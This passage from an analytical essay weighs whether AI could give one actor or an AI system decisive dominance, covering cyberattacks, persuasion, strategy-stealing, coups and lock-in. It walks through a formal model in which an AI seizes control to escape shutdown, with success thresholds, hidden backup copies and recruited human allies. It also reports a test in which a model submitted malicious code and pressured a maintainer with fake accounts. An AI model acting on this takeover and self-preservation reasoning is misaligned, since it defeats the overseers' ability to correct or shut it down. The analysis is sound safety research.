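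Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a leader could keep its secrets. They cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while only level five can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A rival with the skill and computers to use a stolen model immediately gets most of the benefit of the leader's work. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers a leading model gives to paying customers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals who see a decisive lead coming may sabotage it.

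They also question whether any single step in capability would be decisive. An AI system at level 30 might give its owner dominance over a country at level 15 but not over one at level 29. This depends mainly on how quickly new designs can be turned into weapons. Suppose a new kind of drone force would take two years to build with today's factories, and AI makes research ten times as fast but production only twice as fast. The leader then needs a year to build the force. A rival seven months behind will be five-twelfths of the way through building its own when the leader finishes, and will finish seven months later. The leader's research advantage may look enormous, but the leader has only those seven months to use its weapons, against a rival that already has some of the same kind.

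### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might avoid this deadline by growing so much faster than its rivals that it never has to fight them. Suppose the leading country produces a quarter of the world's output, and AI lets its economy double every year while the rest of the world, without the technology, grows by 3 percent a year. In about five years the leader would produce 90 percent of the total. But if the other countries get the technology two years late and also start doubling every year, the leader's share levels off at about 56 percent.

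The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* applies this to particular countries. It predicts that China, which has its own AI industry, would have time to protect its nuclear forces. It argues that Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and conventional forces would become obsolete. Its precedent is the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly under the cost of the arms race without the United States defeating it in war. But Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads after the collapse, and the United States couldn't stop it from developing new ones, which weakens the precedent.

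The growing country could also use its advantage to demand small concessions, each too minor to justify a nuclear war. But, as the essay says, nobody can tell in advance which demand will be one too many. A leader may tolerate a great deal and then react violently to something small. This strategy therefore depends on predicting the opponent.

A company would have to grow much more than a country would to gain a decisive advantage. The discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader thought this too strict, because the team might only need to outmatch the world's armies, or could steal what others produce. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold increase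 would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a government was more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it steal.

Christiano thought a sudden change in what resources are worth was a more realistic danger. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent if AI research capacity went from a small part of the economy to most of its value. The change would have to surprise everyone, since other investors would otherwise buy that capacity first. He thought this was not very likely. Twelve years later, investors are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI computing, so such a surprise seems less likely.

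### Hacking rivals

Cyber operations could halt a rival's AI development more directly. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities that can work as threats, such as nuclear weapons, from covert ones that work only while they are secret. An unknown software flaw is a covert capability, and exploiting it gives the victim a chance to find and repair it. A single attack therefore does not remove the rival's option of catching up.

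Repeated attacks might come close to giving one actor a lasting decisive advantage. Suppose a rival needs a month to recover from each attack, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding a new way in every month. The rival then works about one month in ten, and the attacker's lead grows by about nine months in every ten. One failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas missing one missile submarine in a first strike could bring nuclear retaliation. Because a small edge compounds over many rounds, the victim's best replies are to leave the contest, by cutting its projects off from outside networks, or to raise the stakes.

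Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even wars involving leading cyber powers have seen few cyberattacks with large effects. They take this as a sign that severe, precisely aimed damage is hard to inflict. But that record mostly predates capable AI hackers. Developers can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software, and it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

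### Persuasion

An AI system that could persuade officials to give up would not need to remove their options. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was doing so. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

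Open persuasion works much better, but someone who knows that a conversation is meant to persuade can refuse it or ask another adviser to check the arguments. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that very persuasive AI will work well against unaided people and much less well against leaders with trusted AI advisers, so a country without such advisers would be more exposed. Even so, much less is at stake in an economic policy than in a nation's survival, and nobody has shown that AI can persuade a government to disarm.

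### Could everyone else copy the winner?

Christiano's broader argument against dominance uses an idea from board games. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board, and the game can't end in a draw. In the late 1940s the mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can always win. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as though moving second, because an extra stone never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

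*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) is about people competing with an AI system that doesn't share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains a similar amount. If so, a small lead would stay small, and people who start with 95 percent of the world's resources and have AI they can trust should end up with about 95 percent of the influence.

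The cryptographer Wei Dai objected in the comments that people may be unable to copy a plan they don't understand. An AI that defers to its users will respect their mistakes, and an AI without that restraint can exploit them. Christiano replied that a helpful AI could gather flexible resources for its users without them having to understand how. He accepted that some people might hand their resources to an AI that didn't share their goals because it seemed like a good idea.

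Copying also works less well when a conflict is not zero-sum. Suppose people and an AI have equal forces, and the winner of a war takes everything, worth 1. The war would destroy lives and cities worth 0.4 to the people, but the AI would lose only 0.05 because it can restore lost copies of itself. By the reasoning in Sechser's model of coercion, the people would give up to 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 to avoid fighting, while the AI would give up at most 0.55. The people could therefore make the same threat as the AI and get much less from it.

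The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022) that AI's advantage is largest in tasks with short horizons and clear feedback, such as writing a program or designing a part. Long-term strategy takes place in a noisy world where small errors grow, so they argued that extra intelligence soon stops helping there, much as Heninger argued for chaotic systems. In their view, people could use AI tools for the short tasks and keep the long-term decisions, and an AI with long-term plans of its own would have little advantage over people working this way.

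Since then, models have gone from tasks of minutes to tasks of a day or more, which weakens the claim that long horizons will protect people. The other half of the argument still holds wherever both sides have similar tools, but it has little bearing on cases where one side's tools are far better.

### Why an actor that can bear losses needs a smaller lead

The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells several reasons Bostrom gives why an AI system in that position might behave differently. Most people wouldn't stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states are similarly cautious about their territory, but an AI system need not be. It might also be free of the internal factions that human conspirators have to fear.

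The threat of nuclear retaliation raises the chance of success a state needs before it should attempt dominance. Suppose a state values its present position at 0.5, dominance at 1, and a failed attempt that brings nuclear retaliation at −9. It should try only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. In Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 2, that requires about 4.4 times its rival's effort. If failure merely left the state with nothing, the threshold would be 50 percent, which equal effort provides.

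Backup copies make losses even easier to accept. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI system might not mind losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, since the remaining 1 percent could rebuild. Growing back from 1 percent takes fewer than seven doublings. The essay's writer agreed that such agents need a much smaller lead than a democracy does, and warned that a state could move in that direction too. Once machines do the work that civilians used to do, a ruler has one less practical reason to protect civilians. But copies need chips and electricity, so an AI system that destroyed the factories making its chips could be left with backups it could not run.

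Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows how the fear of being switched off adds to this. His model AI earns a reward r at every step and values each step a little less than the one before, by a factor γ. Its operators shut it down with probability p at each step. Cooperating is worth

$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

to it, and seizing control at a cost C is worth

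$$\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - C$$

With γ at 0.99 and p at 1 percent, cooperation is worth about 50 steps of reward and control is worth 99, not counting the reward lost in taking over. The AI therefore gains by taking over if it loses less than about 49 steps of reward in the process.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that an attempt can fail, that failure is the end of the AI, and that trying has no other downside. The table gives the chance of success at which an attempt becomes worthwhile, and the strength the AI needs to have that chance if Tullock's formula applies with a decisiveness of 2.

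| Chance of shutdown at each step | Chance of success needed | Strength needed, as a multiple of the operators' |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 3.4 |
| 1% | 51% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 17% | 0.45 |

An AI that expects its operators to shut it down soon would attack with less than half their strength. If a hidden copy would survive a failed attack and could still expect 20 steps of reward, the 51 percent figure falls to 38 percent. These results assume an AI whose only goal is its own reward. Saklakov adds that an AI whose goals include a large enough penalty for harming people has no reason to attack.

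In *Decisive strategic advantage without a hard takeoff* (2016), the researcher Kaj Sotala concluded that an AI system may have reason to move against people well before it could be sure of winning. He later proposed the term "major strategic advantage" for the ability to cause a catastrophe for human society without necessarily being able to rule afterward.

A weak AI system could also look for human allies. Grace's readers argued over the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. One noted that many local rebels had joined the Spanish, wrongly expecting to benefit from the victory. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have such help too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion that it could send copies of its code to governments with little to lose and offer to help them dominate the world.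 With allies like these, a smaller lead is enough, but they can also change sides.

### How long would dominance last?

If world domination ended after ten years, rivals would regain the options they had lost. A dominant regime with a 1 percent chance of losing control each year has only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. For a 90 percent chance, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.1 percent.

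One weak point in a lasting advantage is that rivals may rediscover the technical secrets behind it. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which now secures communication on the internet, and kept it secret for years, until outside researchers discovered it independently. Pruet and colleagues expect AI to make such rediscovery easier, because a good enough system can work out a technical secret without stealing anything. They add that outsiders might see no sign of advances made inside a small data center. A dominant actor would therefore have to monitor other people's computers as well as guard its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without today's huge data centers, so the dominant actor would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines.

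The regime could use AI for surveillance. Amadori and colleagues quote Hendrycks and his co-authors' warning that AI surveillance could enable "an unshakable totalitarian regime". They also question whether the winner of an AI race could keep its own country stable, since dominance over foreign rivals does not remove domestic ones.

A ruler needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse, delay or plot. The political scientist Milan Svolik examined dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed about two thirds of them.

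Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power by using AI systems loyal to it in place of the many people whose cooperation a coup has always needed. Developers could also give these systems secret loyalties that nobody else could detect. Soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd give the crowd an option against the ruler, and replacing those soldiers with AI removes it.

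Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman went further in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), arguing that AI could keep a regime's goals fixed for millions of years or more. Human regimes drift because leaders die and their successors want different things. An AI system can keep exact copies of its original goals, compare them regularly and repair any that have changed. If each of five copies has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted between checks, independently of the others, the chance that three or more are corrupted is about 1 in 100,000. Checking more often or keeping more copies lowers that chance further.

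This works against random errors, which Wiener called the Augustinian devil, but less well against a fault that all the copies share or an adversary searching for one. A million enforcers running the same model may all fall for the same trick on the same day, which a million soldiers wouldn't. The calculation also assumes that the original goals were the ones the ruler wanted, which developers can't yet guarantee.

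Current systems sometimes act against their instructions. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model's cyber safeguards had been switched off for the test, and the institute says no harm resulted. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident report as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rapid takeoff would make such failures more likely, and that a country whose AI escapes its control has no decisive advantage, however far ahead the AI is.

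### Conflict between AI and its rulers

A ruler who depends on AI enforcers with goals of their own again faces a strategic contest, now with the enforcers. The philosopher Simon Goldstein analyzes conflict between people and AI in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2026), using Fearon's theory of war between states as failed bargaining. In that theory, two sides that would both lose by fighting should be able to find a deal they both prefer, unless something prevents them from agreeing or keeping their word. Goldstein argues that both obstacles would be worse between people and AI than between countries.

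One obstacle to a deal is poor information. States judge each other's strength from armies and budgets, but nobody can measure an AI system's abilities well, and its reasoning is hard to read. People and AI may also draw different conclusions from the same facts. Each side could then overestimate its chances and refuse a deal that it would have accepted with better information.

The other is commitment. Like Fearon's rising state, an AI whose abilities are growing quickly can't bind its future, stronger self to a bargain it makes today, so people have a reason to act before it gets stronger. The AI knows this, so both sides have the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. Saklakov reaches the same point from the AI's incentives. In his model, no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover.

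Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and AI participation in democratic politics. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), he and the legal scholar Peter Salib proposed giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they would have something to lose in a war. In terms of Saklakov's model, this raises the value of cooperating. If that value rose from 50 to 80 steps of reward, the chance of success an AI would need before it had reason to attack would rise from 51 to 81 percent.

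Rights of this kind would be hard to make believable, because an AI would give them little weight if it expected people to revoke them whenever they felt threatened. A dictator who had chosen AI enforcers because they couldn't bargain would also be especially unlikely to grant such rights.
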